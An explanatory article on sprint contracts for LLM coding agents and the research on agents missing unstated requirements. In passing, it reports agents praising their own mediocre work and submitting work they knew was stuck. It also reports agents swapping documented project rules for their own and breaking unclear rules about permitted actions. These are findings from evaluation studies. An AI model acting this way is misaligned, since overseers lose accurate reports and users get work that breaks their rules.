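# Sprint contracts for LLM agents: agreeing what success means before work begins

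## What a sprint contract is and the failure it is meant to prevent

A sprint contract is a written agreement, made before an AI agent starts work, on what the agent will deliver and how somebody will check it. When the work ends, a reviewer compares the result with the agreement. The practice matters more the longer agents work unsupervised. An agent that misreads its task at the start can carry on for hours and produce something that may run without errors but still be useless to the person who asked for it.

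### Agents, harnesses and the agreement between them

An agent here is a large language model that uses tools over many steps to finish a task. It reads files, runs programs or searches the web, then uses the results to choose its next step. *Omokage* (2026), a study of agents that write code for graphics processors, uses OpenAI's shorter definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks". A language model samples its output from a probability distribution, so the same request can produce different results each time. Engineers therefore wrap the model in a harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory and roles and sets the rules for when it stops.

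In March 2026, Anthropic described a harness with sprint contracts that uses three agents to build whole web applications from a request of one to four sentences. The planner expands the request into a product specification, which it keeps high-level because a wrong technical detail would spread into everything built on it. The generator writes the application in sprints, each a bounded chunk of the job (here, one feature). The evaluator opens the running application in a browser, clicks through it as a user would, and grades what it finds.

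The evaluator is a separate agent because agents are poor judges of their own work. Anthropic's engineer found that they praise it confidently even when a person can see that it is mediocre. Separation alone does not solve this, since the evaluator is also a language model and tends to be generous to other models' output. But the engineer found it much easier to tune a separate evaluator to be sceptical than to make the generator critical of its own work.

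That leaves a space between a high-level specification and the code, and the sprint contract fills it. The sequence runs like this:

1. The generator writes down what it will build in the coming sprint and how to verify success.
2. The evaluator reviews the proposal, and the two agents revise it until they agree.
3. The generator builds.
4. The evaluator tests the result against the agreed criteria.
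5. Shortfalls go back to the generator for repair.

The last three steps form a closed loop in which the evaluator compares results with the agreed definition of success and returns whatever falls short. The contract defines success through criteria, which are statements about the result that a check can find true or false. In one run, a one-sentence request for a retro game maker grew into 16 features over ten sprints, and the contract for the third sprint, which covered the level editor, had 27 criteria. The evaluator also graded each sprint with a rubric, a written set of criteria for finished work, that covered product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. Each of these had a hard threshold, a minimum score that good scores on the others could not offset.

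### Where the term comes from

The term "sprint contract" was used in Scrum before LLM agents existed. Scrum organises software teams' work into short fixed periods called sprints, and a product owner decides what the team should build. NKD Agility's *Do you have a contract between the Product Owner and the Team?*, a consultancy's web page updated in April 2010, recommends a "Sprint Contract" between the two. The agreement covers one sprint and has no commercial force, and the parties confirm it by e-mail when the sprint begins. The team promises to do its best to deliver an agreed set of features to a defined standard of quality, and the product owner promises not to change the instructions until the sprint ends.

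Anthropic's version has no product owner. Both parties to the contract are language models, and the evaluator's only source for what the user wants is the planner's specification. The agents write down specific tests for each sprint, which is more exact than the general "Definition of Done" that the 2010 page relies on for quality. Anthropic later removed the sprints and their contracts, but kept the planner and the evaluator, when a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, could build coherently for over two hours without sprints.

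The term appeared again in May 2026, when Wang, Han and colleagues set out to formalise the "Sprint Contract" in *Multi-Paradigm Agent Interaction in Practice*, which presents buddyMe, an open-source agent framework. Their contract covers a whole task instead of one chunk. It is a structured document with a summary of the requirement, the deliverables, the success criteria, a technical outline, the risks and a plan. The framework passes it to the evaluating agent once the work is done. Their reference list includes neither Scrum nor Anthropic's article, so it is unclear whether they borrowed the name or came up with it independently.

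They also make the boldest claim for the method, that the loop prevents a common failure: "technically correct output that nonetheless fails to address the user's actual needs". They reason that it does so because the contract defines success before execution and the evaluation measures results against that definition. The mechanism is plausible, but their experiments do not compare runs with and without a contract, so the claim rests on reasoning about the design. The strength of that reasoning depends on what exactly the failure consists of.

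### The failure, with an invented example

In an invented case that will serve as the running example, a user asks an agent for "a weekly CSV export of customer orders". A CSV is a plain-text table that most business software can read. The agent writes a script that produces the file every week. The file is valid, it lists every order, and all the tests pass, but the accounts team cannot use it because its ledger imports one row per invoice, with refunds already deducted.

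Suppose a customer places one order for $120, the shop bills it as two invoices of $80 and $40, and then refunds $15 on the second. The export shows one row of $120, but the ledger needs two rows, of $80 and $25. Nothing in the file is false, and a reviewer who compares it with the request will find no fault.

Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, offer a vocabulary precise enough to say where this went wrong. They split a software task into stakeholder intent *I* (what the responsible people want), stated requirements *R*, an environment model *M* (the assumptions about where the program will run), an evaluator *E* and the program *P*. Outside all of these lies the real world, *W*. In the orders example the parts look like this:

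| Part | In the orders export |
| --- | --- |
| Intent, *I* | The accounts team can load each week's sales into its ledger |
| Requirements, *R* | "A weekly CSV export of customer orders" |
| Environment model, *M* | A test database with sample orders, and no ledger |
| Real world, *W* | A ledger that takes one row per invoice, net of refunds |
| Evaluator, *E* | Tests that the file appears weekly, opens correctly and lists the orders |
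| Program, *P* | The export script |

An agent revises *P* until *E*(*P*, *R*, *M*) = pass, while the requirements *R*, the environment model *M* and the evaluator *E* stay fixed. Work can go wrong in several places, which people often fail to distinguish when they complain that "the agent got it wrong".

The simplest failure is work that misses a stated requirement. If the script ran monthly instead of weekly, a test would fail and the agent would fix it. The loop exists to catch ordinary defects like this.

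A weak check can accept a defective program. Suppose a script drops every order placed in the last hour of Sunday, and the sample data contains no such orders. The tests pass even though the program violates the requirements. Krentsel and colleagues call this an evaluation gap. Such gaps are common in real projects. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' attempts to fix slow code and found that nine of the 30 fixes that maintainers had merged either brought no significant gain or made performance worse on the main workload. Only one in every nine fixes came with a test of the performance property, and most of the tests that maintainers merged also passed on the unfixed code, so passing them was no evidence that the fix worked.

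The orders export has a different problem, in that the script satisfies the requirements as written, but those requirements don't fully describe what was needed. Krentsel and colleagues call the distance between *R* and *I* the requirement gap, and trace it to omission, ambiguity, conflict or change. At least two of these apply to the export. Nobody mentioned refunds, which is an omission, and "orders" is ambiguous because it could mean either what customers bought or what the shop billed.

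The ledger's import format is a fact about the world, so a test environment without a ledger has what Krentsel and colleagues call a model gap, a distance between *M* and *W*. But the missing requirement is a separate gap and needs its own repair. Adding a copy of the ledger to the test environment would change nothing unless the file is required to load into it. That requirement, in turn, is little help if the agent tests the file against last year's version of the ledger. The export needs both repairs, and the requirement comes first because without it nobody would think of testing against a ledger.

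### Verification, validation and what a contract can reach

Software engineers have long distinguished verification, which means checking whether a program meets its stated requirements, from validation, which means checking whether it meets its users' needs. In Krentsel and colleagues' terms, verification supports the claim that *P* satisfies *R* under *M*, and validation concerns the larger claim that *P* satisfies *I* in *W*. The orders export is technically correct but wrong in the sense that it passes verification and fails validation.

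A sprint contract creates a verification loop that compares results with a written definition of success. The loop is well suited to catching missed requirements because the evaluator works through an explicit list. It can also expose weak checks because, unlike an ordinary specification, a contract requires the generator to propose its tests before it has any work to defend. A reviewer can then ask whether the test for completeness would fail if Sunday night's orders were missing. Krentsel and colleagues note that, for fixed requirements and a fixed environment model, a sound formal proof could in principle close the evaluation gap.

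The requirement gap is harder to close because a contract is also a statement of requirements. Intent has no authoritative written form in this scheme, and anything written down about it becomes part of *R*. If the generator and the evaluator both start from "a weekly CSV export of customer orders", they can revise the contract for many rounds and never learn that a ledger exists. Krentsel and colleagues argue that in automated review generally, more reviewers with the same documents will examine the program more thoroughly but bring no new evidence that the documents are right. Anthropic's game maker is a mild case. Even with detailed contracts and a tuned evaluator, nothing in the finished application showed that the user had to create sprites and game entities before filling a level with them, and the engineer discovered this by poking around.

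A contract can address the requirement gap only if someone who knows the need helps draft it or reads it. An accounts clerk could quickly strike out "one row per order" before the agent has written any code. An agent with access to the ledger's import instructions might also catch it. Wang and colleagues' claim that the loop can prevent technically correct but useless output holds to the extent that the definition of success already includes the need.

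Tacheny, Mens and Mahmoudi (2026), in *Mind the Intent Gap*, explain why thin written requirements, which have always been common, are now a more pressing problem. A human developer with a thin ticket knew the system, remembered earlier discussions and could ask a colleague. An agent has its training and whatever the harness supplies. It can ask the person who prompted it, but in a team that person often doesn't know the answer. The agent then invents or ignores whatever stays unanswered and returns something that looks complete. In their own method, used at a Belgian software company, people from several disciplines agree on the intent in writing before any agent builds. After the build, the team checks the product against the *stated* intent in a step called "Validate". Strictly, this is closer to verification, although the people checking know what they really intended and can send the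 work all the way back if they now understand the change differently.

Even when the right people help write it, a contract can narrow the requirement gap but can't prove that the gap is closed. People can often judge a concrete result more easily than they can state the rule behind their judgment, and they change what they want once they see something working. Krentsel and colleagues allow an exception for tightly bounded tasks, though few business requests are that simple. If all anyone wants from an 8-bit adder is the correct sum, modulo 256, for every pair of inputs, then the requirement can match the intent exactly.

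### How common the failure is

The most direct evidence comes from a March 2026 study by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents. The study used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects in which an automated grader runs tests on each proposed fix. METR wanted to know whether fixes that pass would be good enough for the people who run the projects. It had four active maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest review 296 AI-written pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a maintainer can merge or send back. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each one.

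The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written pull requests that passed the tests. That figure already allows for the maintainers' inconsistency. METR mixed in 47 human-written fixes that the projects had previously merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them the second time. METR then expressed every score as a share of this baseline, so a model with a raw merge rate of 34% counts as 50%. After the adjustment, merge rates still averaged about 24 percentage points below the automated grader's scores. Under a looser standard, which counted every fix that a maintainer rated as more than 80% of the way to mergeable, scores were again roughly half of the grader's.

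The maintainers sent work back for three main reasons. Some fixes did not resolve the issue or had bugs of their own. Some broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's standards. These are not all the same failure. If a fix passes the tests but leaves the issue unresolved, the tests were weak, which is an evaluation gap. A fix that works but breaks the project's conventions is closer to the orders export, because it does what the issue asked but misses something the maintainers wanted. Among the newer Claude models in the sample, complaints shifted towards quality. The study is therefore strong evidence that maintainers may not want a fix that passes the tests, but weaker evidence of how often the requirements were at fault.

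METR does not present the result as a limit on what agents can do, because the agents had one attempt each and no chance to revise, while human developers normally get comments and try again. It thinks better prompting could fix many of the complaints. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) gives some support to METR's caution. In that paper's analysis, agents' pull requests succeeded when the agents took part in review and moved towards what the reviewers expected. On the other hand, METR told the maintainers in its study to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents.

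Merged changes may still need fixing. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests by agents and found that their odds of receiving later fixes were 1.62 times those of human pull requests in the same repositories. When merged, the changes that later needed fixes looked nearly the same as the rest. Some of those fixes must concern ordinary bugs, so the figure is better evidence of the limits of acceptance checks than of misunderstood needs.

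METR's study covers five models from 2024 and 2025, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer measurements show both progress and a remaining gap. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, built in June to test whether a maintainer would merge the agent's work. Maintainers wrote the grading criteria and marked some as blockers, and a solution that fails any blocker scores zero. The task descriptions are deliberately short, so the agent has to infer a good deal.

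One task asks for a new function that the program must use to print every warning. Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line of a long warning through the function and printed the remaining lines directly. The result is identical on screen, but the code fails a blocker because anyone who later changes where the function sends its output would split the message in two.

Opus 4.8 led that first version with 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks. By late October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reported Claude Opus 5.5 at 54.6% on a revision of the first version and at 45.5% on a new, harder set, with GPT-6 Astra close behind. These numbers are averages of weighted rubric scores, which Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* distinguishes from the share of solutions that clear every blocker.

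Cognition interprets the results as showing that models have become very good at following long, careful specifications but still struggle to infer what a user wants and to respect unstated constraints. If that is right, a sprint contract gives models the kind of task they do well by turning a loose request into explicit criteria. However, the comparison uses different benchmarks with different tasks. A cleaner test would give agents the same job with and without the detailed specification.

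The pattern is similar outside programming. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on the regular work of Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI progress, and graded them by the standards Epoch applies to its own staff. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average. Hong and colleagues count that as failure, since Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if an employee had submitted it. They had already removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a later round with newer models, in which none of the six tested met the employee standard.

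In the October round, the models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on work that required judgment or picking up a pattern from examples. Fable 5.1 had many samples of Epoch's graphic style, but it drew a chart so crowded with information that it failed to communicate. Epoch's designer produced a clean, simple chart for the same task.

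## Finding out what the user needs before drafting

A contract can only cover needs that are known when it is drafted, so the first step is to collect the requirements that the request leaves out. An agent that only asks questions or only reads files will miss some of them.

### Three kinds of missing requirement

Users know some requirements but don't mention them, often because they seem too obvious. Other requirements are on record in the project's files and logs, and the user may never have heard of them. A few don't exist in anyone's mind yet, because people form them only when they see a result. The invented orders export has one of each:

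| What is missing | How to find it | In the orders export |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Something the user knows but did not say | Ask | The ledger needs amounts with refunds already deducted |
| Something the project's files and records show | Investigate | The ledger takes one row per invoice, as its import template in the repository shows |
| Something nobody knows until they see a result | Deliver a small piece early | What to do about a refund on an invoice that is already in the ledger |

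Researchers tend to study one kind of missing requirement at a time. In many benchmarks, a simulated user can answer every question, so the agent only has to ask. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) models users who form their intent in response to what the assistant shows them. In TiGanEval, a benchmark from October 2026, the missing requirements are in the project, and the user can't supply them. A good score on one kind is weak evidence that an agent can handle the others.

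*π-Bench* (2026) mixes the kinds of hidden need and records how each one comes to light. It has 100 tasks for simulated users in five occupations, including a pharmacist and a law trainee. The agent may meet a need without being told, it may ask about it, or the user may have to volunteer it. GPT-5.4 did best, meeting or asking about 67% of the needs before the user raised them. The simulated user always brings up the rest, but an accounts clerk who has never heard of the agent will not.

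### What the project already contains

The fullest evidence on investigating what users need comes from *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which introduces TiGanEval. The researchers first examined 100 real sessions between developers and coding agents, with an average of 17 user messages each. Annotators judged that in 56% of the sessions, the first instruction did not cover everything that later turned out to be necessary. They also judged that the agent could have inferred 52% of the useful requirements users added later in those sessions, using information it already had.

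The second figure probably overstates what an agent could find before drafting a contract, because it counts evidence from the whole session up to that point, including error messages and the results of the agent's earlier work. The sample is also narrow. The sessions in *SWE-chat* (2026) come from open-source developers who chose to log their work on public repositories, and office staff may leave out different things.

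In the example Liu and colleagues use throughout, an online checkout keeps timing out and the user asks for a module that retries the payment. The logs show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through and only the response was lost, so the module would charge customers twice. TiGanEval turns this problem into 64 tasks, 40 in software engineering and 24 in research. Each task has five requirements that a program can check. The opening instruction covers none of them in 39% of the tasks, one of them in 50%, and two in the rest, but the agent can discover all five from the code, the records or experiments.

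The agents worked under three conditions:

- **Literal:** the instruction is incomplete, and the prompt tells the agent to treat it as the complete specification and infer nothing more.
- **Partial:** the instruction is equally incomplete, but the prompt calls it evidence and tells the agent to inspect the project and run experiments.
- **Full:** the prompt is the same as in the partial condition, and the instruction states every requirement.

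In the literal and partial conditions, the agent could deliver up to four times. After a failed delivery, the simulated user described a problem that had come up in use, such as a double charge. In the full condition the agent had one attempt. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which the work met all five requirements, for four of the eight frontier models:

| Model | Literal, first delivery | Partial, first delivery | Partial, after four | Full |
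| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.1 | 10.9 | 29.7 | 64.1 |
| Kimi-K3 | 3.1 | 21.9 | 59.4 | 75.0 |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 10.9 | 28.1 | 62.5 | 81.3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 9.4 | 10.9 | 31.3 | 78.1 |

Across the eight models, the success rate on first delivery was 53 to 67 percentage points lower with the partial instruction than with the full one. This measure is strict because work that meets four of five requirements counts as a failure. The share of requirements met fell less, by 23 to 43 points. The test included no Claude or Gemini models, so the results may not apply to the strongest systems of late 2026.

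Prompting agents to treat the instruction as evidence, rather than take it literally, raised the share of requirements met at the first delivery by 16 to 34 points. This is an easy gain for harness designers, but every model still fell well short of its full-information result. Asking questions could not close the gap, because the simulated user didn't know the missing requirements either.

Liu and colleagues then audited 100 failed runs from the partial condition, drawn from the eight frontier models and four small open ones. In 72 of them the agent had mishandled evidence about the requirements:

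- In 25 runs, it replaced a rule that the project documents with one of its own and kept defending it.
- In 21, it replayed recorded data, the output showed the violation, and it changed nothing.
- In 11, it repaired the instance that the user had reported and left the underlying rule unmet.
- In 10, it followed a mistaken belief of the user's although the records contradicted it.
- In 5, it never ran the experiment that would have settled the matter.

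Another 24 runs collapsed, for example by repeating the same call endlessly, and 14 of those came from the small Qwen and Gemma models. In the last four runs, a repair broke something that had worked. Access to the evidence was therefore rarely enough. Requiring the generator to name the file or record behind each requirement it proposes might help a reviewer spot invented rules, but the study did not try this.

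Models also differ in how many requirements they find before anyone complains. One task asks for a nightly check that a company's services still match their declared settings, but the instruction states only one of the five requirements. Kimi-K3 found two more in the project's records and met three in its first delivery. GPT-5.6-Luna met only the stated one at first, then met all five after three complaints. GPT-5.6-Sol met two and never met more. Under the literal prompt, GPT-5.6-Luna failed even the stated requirement, because its details were in the project and not in the message.

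The research tasks were harder than the software tasks because their missing requirements, such as ranges and controls, cause no error, so the agent has to find them in the records. An unstated software requirement usually shows up when the agent runs something. With the partial instruction, the frontier models reached 56% to 81% of their full-information score on the software tasks but only 30% to 66% on research. The orders export is software, but its ledger template is like the research records, because the script runs without error even if the agent never opens the template.

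### Why a planning phase did not help

Many coding tools have a plan mode, which makes the agent investigate and write a plan before it changes anything. Liu and colleagues tested whether a plan mode would help in the partial condition. In the first phase, the agent could read files, run experiments and question the user, but it had no tools for editing or delivering. The phase ended when it wrote a plan that listed each change, the reason for it and a way to validate it. The agent then got the editing and delivery tools back and carried out the plan.

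None of the three models tested succeeded more often. GPT-5.6-Luna stayed at 3.1%, Kimi-K3 fell from 21.9% to 17.2%, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 25.0% to 21.9%. With 64 tasks, those drops are only three tasks and two tasks, so they prove little on their own. The share of requirements met is stronger evidence. It fell by 13.5 points for Kimi-K3 and 11.3 for DeepSeek, far more than DeepSeek's scores varied between repeated runs. GPT-5.6-Luna gained 4.3 points, which could be noise.

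The transcripts suggest that this is because the agents often stopped exploring too early, wrote a plan that covered only part of the task, and then carried it out faithfully. A sprint contract can fail in the same way, since an agent drafts it from the same instruction and files. It may even make the problem worse, because an incomplete understanding becomes the official target.

Still, the experiment did not test a contract. The plan listed code changes, whereas a contract lists conditions the result must meet, and no evaluator reviewed the plan or checked the delivered work against it. An evaluator might have noticed the gaps, although results from SLR-Eval suggest that reviewers tend to miss omissions.

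A contract may also require what plans usually lack. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) compared what three coding agents worked out before coding with a validated list of what they should have established. Claude Code, averaged over six models, covered 79.7% of the points about where to make a change, 64.5% of those about how to make it, and 41.6% of those about constraints and validation. Codex and OpenCode showed the same decline from lower starting points. Codex also covered only 41.9% of the points about what the data means, a category that would include the difference between an order and an invoice. A contract at least requires an agent to write down how to verify the work, but the agent may still write the wrong thing.

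### Whether agents notice that something is missing

An agent asks a useful question only if it notices a gap, and several benchmarks have found agents poor at noticing. In *InteractWeb-Bench*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 404 website-building tasks from simulated users who were terse, rambling, vague or self-contradictory, and let the agents ask for clarification at any step. The models averaged between 0.01 and 0.94 clarifying actions per task, and fewer than 40% of each model's questions addressed a hidden requirement. Qwen3.6-Plus did better with too much information than with too little, completing 54% of the weighted requirements for rambling users but 27% for terse ones. Wang, Hu and colleagues call building straight from a flawed request "blind execution". They did not test the strongest models of the time, so their results may make agents look worse than they were.

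Whether a model asks questions before starting work depends partly on the prompt. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) took the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified and had a model remove much of their detail, while a simulated user kept the complete versions. When the prompt required questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate on complete issues. When the prompt only allowed questions, it asked nothing in 44% of the cases that called for one. Telling it that questions were critical to success cut that to 18%. The same wording led Llama 3.1 70B to ask questions on 93% of the issues that were already complete. Qwen 3 Coder asked nothing under any wording.

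Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, put a number on both kinds of error. Their 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in database queries, each contain three to five "blockers", which are missing, ambiguous or contradictory pieces of information. Recall is the share of blockers that the agent's questions resolve. Precision is the share of its questions that target a blocker. The combined score is

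Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four of five blockers has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, and scores 14.5%. The formula thus penalises an agent that asks too many questions as well as one that asks none.

With all the information up front, the four models solved 75% to 89% of the tasks within three attempts. When they had to decide when to ask for missing information, they solved 4% to 24%. The drop is steep partly because the tasks are designed so that an agent can't pass without resolving every blocker. The GPT models seldom noticed that information was missing, while Claude Opus 4.6 often noticed that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

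Trinh and colleagues also tested whether agents could spot the gaps from the task description alone. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the blockers when it could explore the database and run queries, and 11% when it could not. Most questions occur to an agent only after it has examined the material. Exploration also makes the questions better. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 read the code first and asked roughly four questions per issue, while Qwen 3 Coder asked six at once and learned hardly any more, since it could have found some of the answers in the code. An agent should therefore investigate first, then ask its questions, and only then draft the contract.

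Some gaps in a request are hard to notice because the agent still finishes the work. For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 48 tasks, one complete and six with something vague or missing, and ran them 20,160 times across five models and four harnesses. When the goal was unclear, completion fell 57 points below the complete version. When the context was unclear, agents used 66,600 more tokens on average. When the rules about permitted actions were unclear, completion fell by only 2 points, but compliance with those rules fell by 73. Huang and colleagues estimate that fully answering the questions agents actually asked would allow much of the unfinished work to be completed but would not prevent most of the violations.

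An agent can miss a refund rule as easily as a restriction on what it may do, because the export runs smoothly without the rule. The harness therefore should not wait until the agent gets stuck. It can require the agent to ask a few questions every time, such as who will use the result and what they will do with it next.

Training may ease the problem. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for questions that addressed a blocker and penalised it for irrelevant ones. The model then asked better questions and solved more tasks, and the gains from training on database queries carried over to software engineering. An agent trained with *CLEAT* (2026), another method, correctly judged in 84% of cases whether an instruction needed clarification.

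### When a question is still worth asking

A contract settles questions before the work starts, and the best evidence for doing so comes from an experiment on timing. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, took 84 incomplete tasks from three benchmarks and supplied the missing information at fixed points in the agent's work. Because the researchers chose the moment, the result does not depend on whether the agent would have thought to ask. The effect was clearest on MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of short tasks with software tools. The figures are the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded:

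| When the answer arrived | Goal was missing | Data source was missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After 10% of the work | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| After 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| After 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| After 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| After 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

An answer about the goal lost most of its value after the first tenth of the work, which is the first action or two in these tasks of 6 to 20 actions. An answer about the data source was less valuable at the start and lost value more slowly, until about the halfway point. An agent can partly work out where data comes from by looking around, but everything it does depends on its understanding of the goal.

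The paper's detailed results don't support the abstract's stronger claim that an answer past the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than no answer. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of code repair tasks, agents that got an answer about the goal after 90% of the work still had a success rate of 0.71, compared with 0.46 with no answer. On the third benchmark, the agents failed so often, even with complete instructions, that timing hardly mattered. Many of the groups are also small, and the goal figures in the table are based on 18 cases. The experiment supports asking about the goal early, but it gives no reason to hold back a late question.

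Without a rule about when to ask the user questions, agents often ask late or not at all. In 300 unscripted sessions, GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52% of its sessions, and its first question came on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of its sessions, around the midpoint, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. These models are old by now, but a harness with a contract stage would not have to rely on the model's timing, because it can make the agent ask before it builds.

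*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) tested nearly that arrangement with newer models. Its 100 tasks come from real software jobs on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, where each client had paid at least $4,000. The agent interviews a simulated client for as long as it chooses, then builds the software with no further help. It takes a quiz on what the client wants in a separate run, so that the quiz questions can't give it hints for the build. GPT-6 Astra did best, scoring 87.5% on the quiz and producing working software in 67% of the tasks. Across nine models, those with higher quiz scores also tended to produce working software more often (a correlation of 0.89), although a stronger model may simply be better at both.

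The original conversations also support asking questions early. On average, 69% of the requirements that clients revealed after their first message came up in the first quarter of the conversation. But nearly a third came up later, and the timestamps don't show when the freelancers began to build.

The form of a question also matters. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes TiCoder, a system that generates several candidate programs from one request and looks for inputs on which they disagree. It then shows the user one of these inputs with a possible output and asks whether the output is right. For "find the shared elements from two lists", a single example settles whether duplicates should stay. People who don't work in software can answer such questions too. In a small study of 15 professional developers working on benchmark problems, the share of AI-written code that they judged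 correctly rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder.

In the orders export, the agent would first look through the repository and find the ledger's import template, which has columns for invoice number, date and amount. That settles the one-row-per-invoice rule without asking anyone. The template does not show whether the amount is before or after refunds, so the agent should ask the accounts clerk, since whoever typed the request may not know. It should describe the $120 order with $15 refunded on its second invoice and ask whether the ledger should receive $80 and $25 or $80 and $40, because a general question like "How should I handle refunds?" invites a vague reply.

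### Needs that only a result brings out

An agent can't find a requirement by reading or asking if nobody has formed it yet. *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026) gives an idea of how common such requirements are. In a study of interfaces that show users prompts to react to, participants rated where 169 of their preferences had come from. They attributed 63% to seeing the prompt and said the rest had already been on their minds. The share is probably lower for a ledger import, because the participants were shaping generated interfaces, where taste plays a large part.

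The remedy is to deliver something small while changes are still easy to make. For the export, the agent could produce one file for one past week before it builds the weekly schedule, and the clerk could load it into a test copy of the ledger. Suppose the clerk then notices a refund from that week for an invoice entered in the ledger the week before. The accounts team has always corrected such cases by hand and never needed a rule, so the agent would not have found one by reading the repository or asking. The clerk decides that the refund should appear as a separate negative row. Because no contract is in force yet, the agent can add this rule to the draft instead of having to change an existing agreement.

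Somebody has to turn that reaction into a rule, and TiGanEval suggests that agents should not do it alone. After a failed delivery, its simulated user reports only a symptom, not the requirement behind it. The frontier models met 45% of the requirements behind those symptoms at the next delivery and another 15% at the one after, and they missed the remaining 40% both times. Yet the same models met 84% of those missed requirements when the instruction stated them as rules. If the clerk complains that one refund is missing from the file, the agent may fix that refund and nothing else. The draft should instead contain the general rule, in words the clerk has confirmed: a refund on an invoice already in the ledger appears as a negative row in the next weekly file.

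## Writing the success criteria

The agent in the orders example now has the ledger's rules for invoices and refunds, and the contract must restate them as success criteria. One published format is a reasonable start, but experiments suggest that its headings omit the most important kinds of criteria.

### The parts of the document

Wang and colleagues publish the schema that their framework, buddyMe, uses for its sprint contracts. It has six parts:

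| Part | What it holds | In the orders export |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requirement summary | Two or three sentences on what the user needs | The accounts team loads each week's sales into its ledger and needs a file that the ledger accepts |
| Key deliverables | What the agent will hand over | The weekly file, and the script and schedule that produce it |
| Success criteria | Statements that a check can verify | The eight criteria at the end of this section |
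| Technical approach | An outline of how the agent means to work | Read invoices and refunds from the shop's database |
| Risk areas | Where the work could fail | The import template in the repository may be out of date |
| Plan | Steps tagged as search, create, edit or verify | Search: read the template. Create: write the script. Verify: load one file into a test ledger |

When the work ends, buddyMe's evaluator counts how many deliverables and criteria the work has met and lists anything missing or over-designed. It also rates how much the executed steps overlap with the planned ones.

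The overlap rating is the doubtful part. Anthropic's engineer thought it smarter to hold agents to their deliverables and let them work out the path. Suppose the plan for the export is to read refunds from the shop's database, but the agent finds that only the payment provider has a complete list. If the plan is binding, the agent must either break the contract or deliver an incorrect file. The approach and the plan are still worth writing, because a reviewer can spot a mistaken assumption in them, but the agent should be free to depart from both. If the user cares about some aspect of the method, the criteria can include it as a prohibition, such as "the script never writes to the shop's database".

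Listing a risk does little unless it leads to a criterion. For example, if the template might be outdated, the contract can require that the file load into the current ledger.

The schema requires only that the success criteria be verifiable. A generator could list only criteria like "the file has a header row" and leave out everything the accounts team cares about.

### What a light template leaves out

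An experiment from November 2026 shows how much the headings can matter. For *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, Onagh and Nayebi (2026) had 72 people trained in requirements engineering write a small Python program with ChatGPT-4o. Half wrote a function that suggests free meeting times, and half wrote one that checks whether limited resources can cover a set of requests. Onagh and Nayebi deliberately left rules out of both task descriptions.

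The participants worked at three levels of explicitness, with 24 people at each:

- The first group wrote no specification and prompted the model as they liked.
- The second group first filled in a light template with the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions.
- The third group filled in a longer template that also asked for functional requirements, invariants, prohibited behaviour, edge cases and tie-breaking rules.

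An invariant is a property that holds in every valid run, for example that no suggested meeting overlaps an existing one. A tie-breaking rule decides between results that would otherwise all be acceptable.

The researchers then ran 33 hidden tests on each program. Each test targeted one type of failure, and the middle rows show the percentage of tests of each type that failed. The last two rows compare the pass rate participants predicted with the real one, in percentage points, before and after a change to the requirements.

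| | No specification | Light template | Explicit obligations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tests failed, out of 33 | 21.5 | 19.7 | 11.4 |
| Invariant violations | 93% | 85% | 31% |
| Unsupported assumptions | 58% | 50% | 24% |
| Omitted constraints | 76% | 71% | 51% |
| Edge cases | 48% | 48% | 31% |
| Tie-breaking | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Overestimate before the change | +22.8 | +5.7 | −22.2 |
| Overestimate after the change | +22.7 | −17.4 | −18.2 |

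The light template reduced failures by 8.7% and the explicit one by 47.2%. buddyMe's schema is closer to the light template because it has no heading for invariants, prohibited behaviour, edge cases or tie-breaking rules. Even with the explicit template, the programs failed a third of the tests, and only one of the 24 passed them all.

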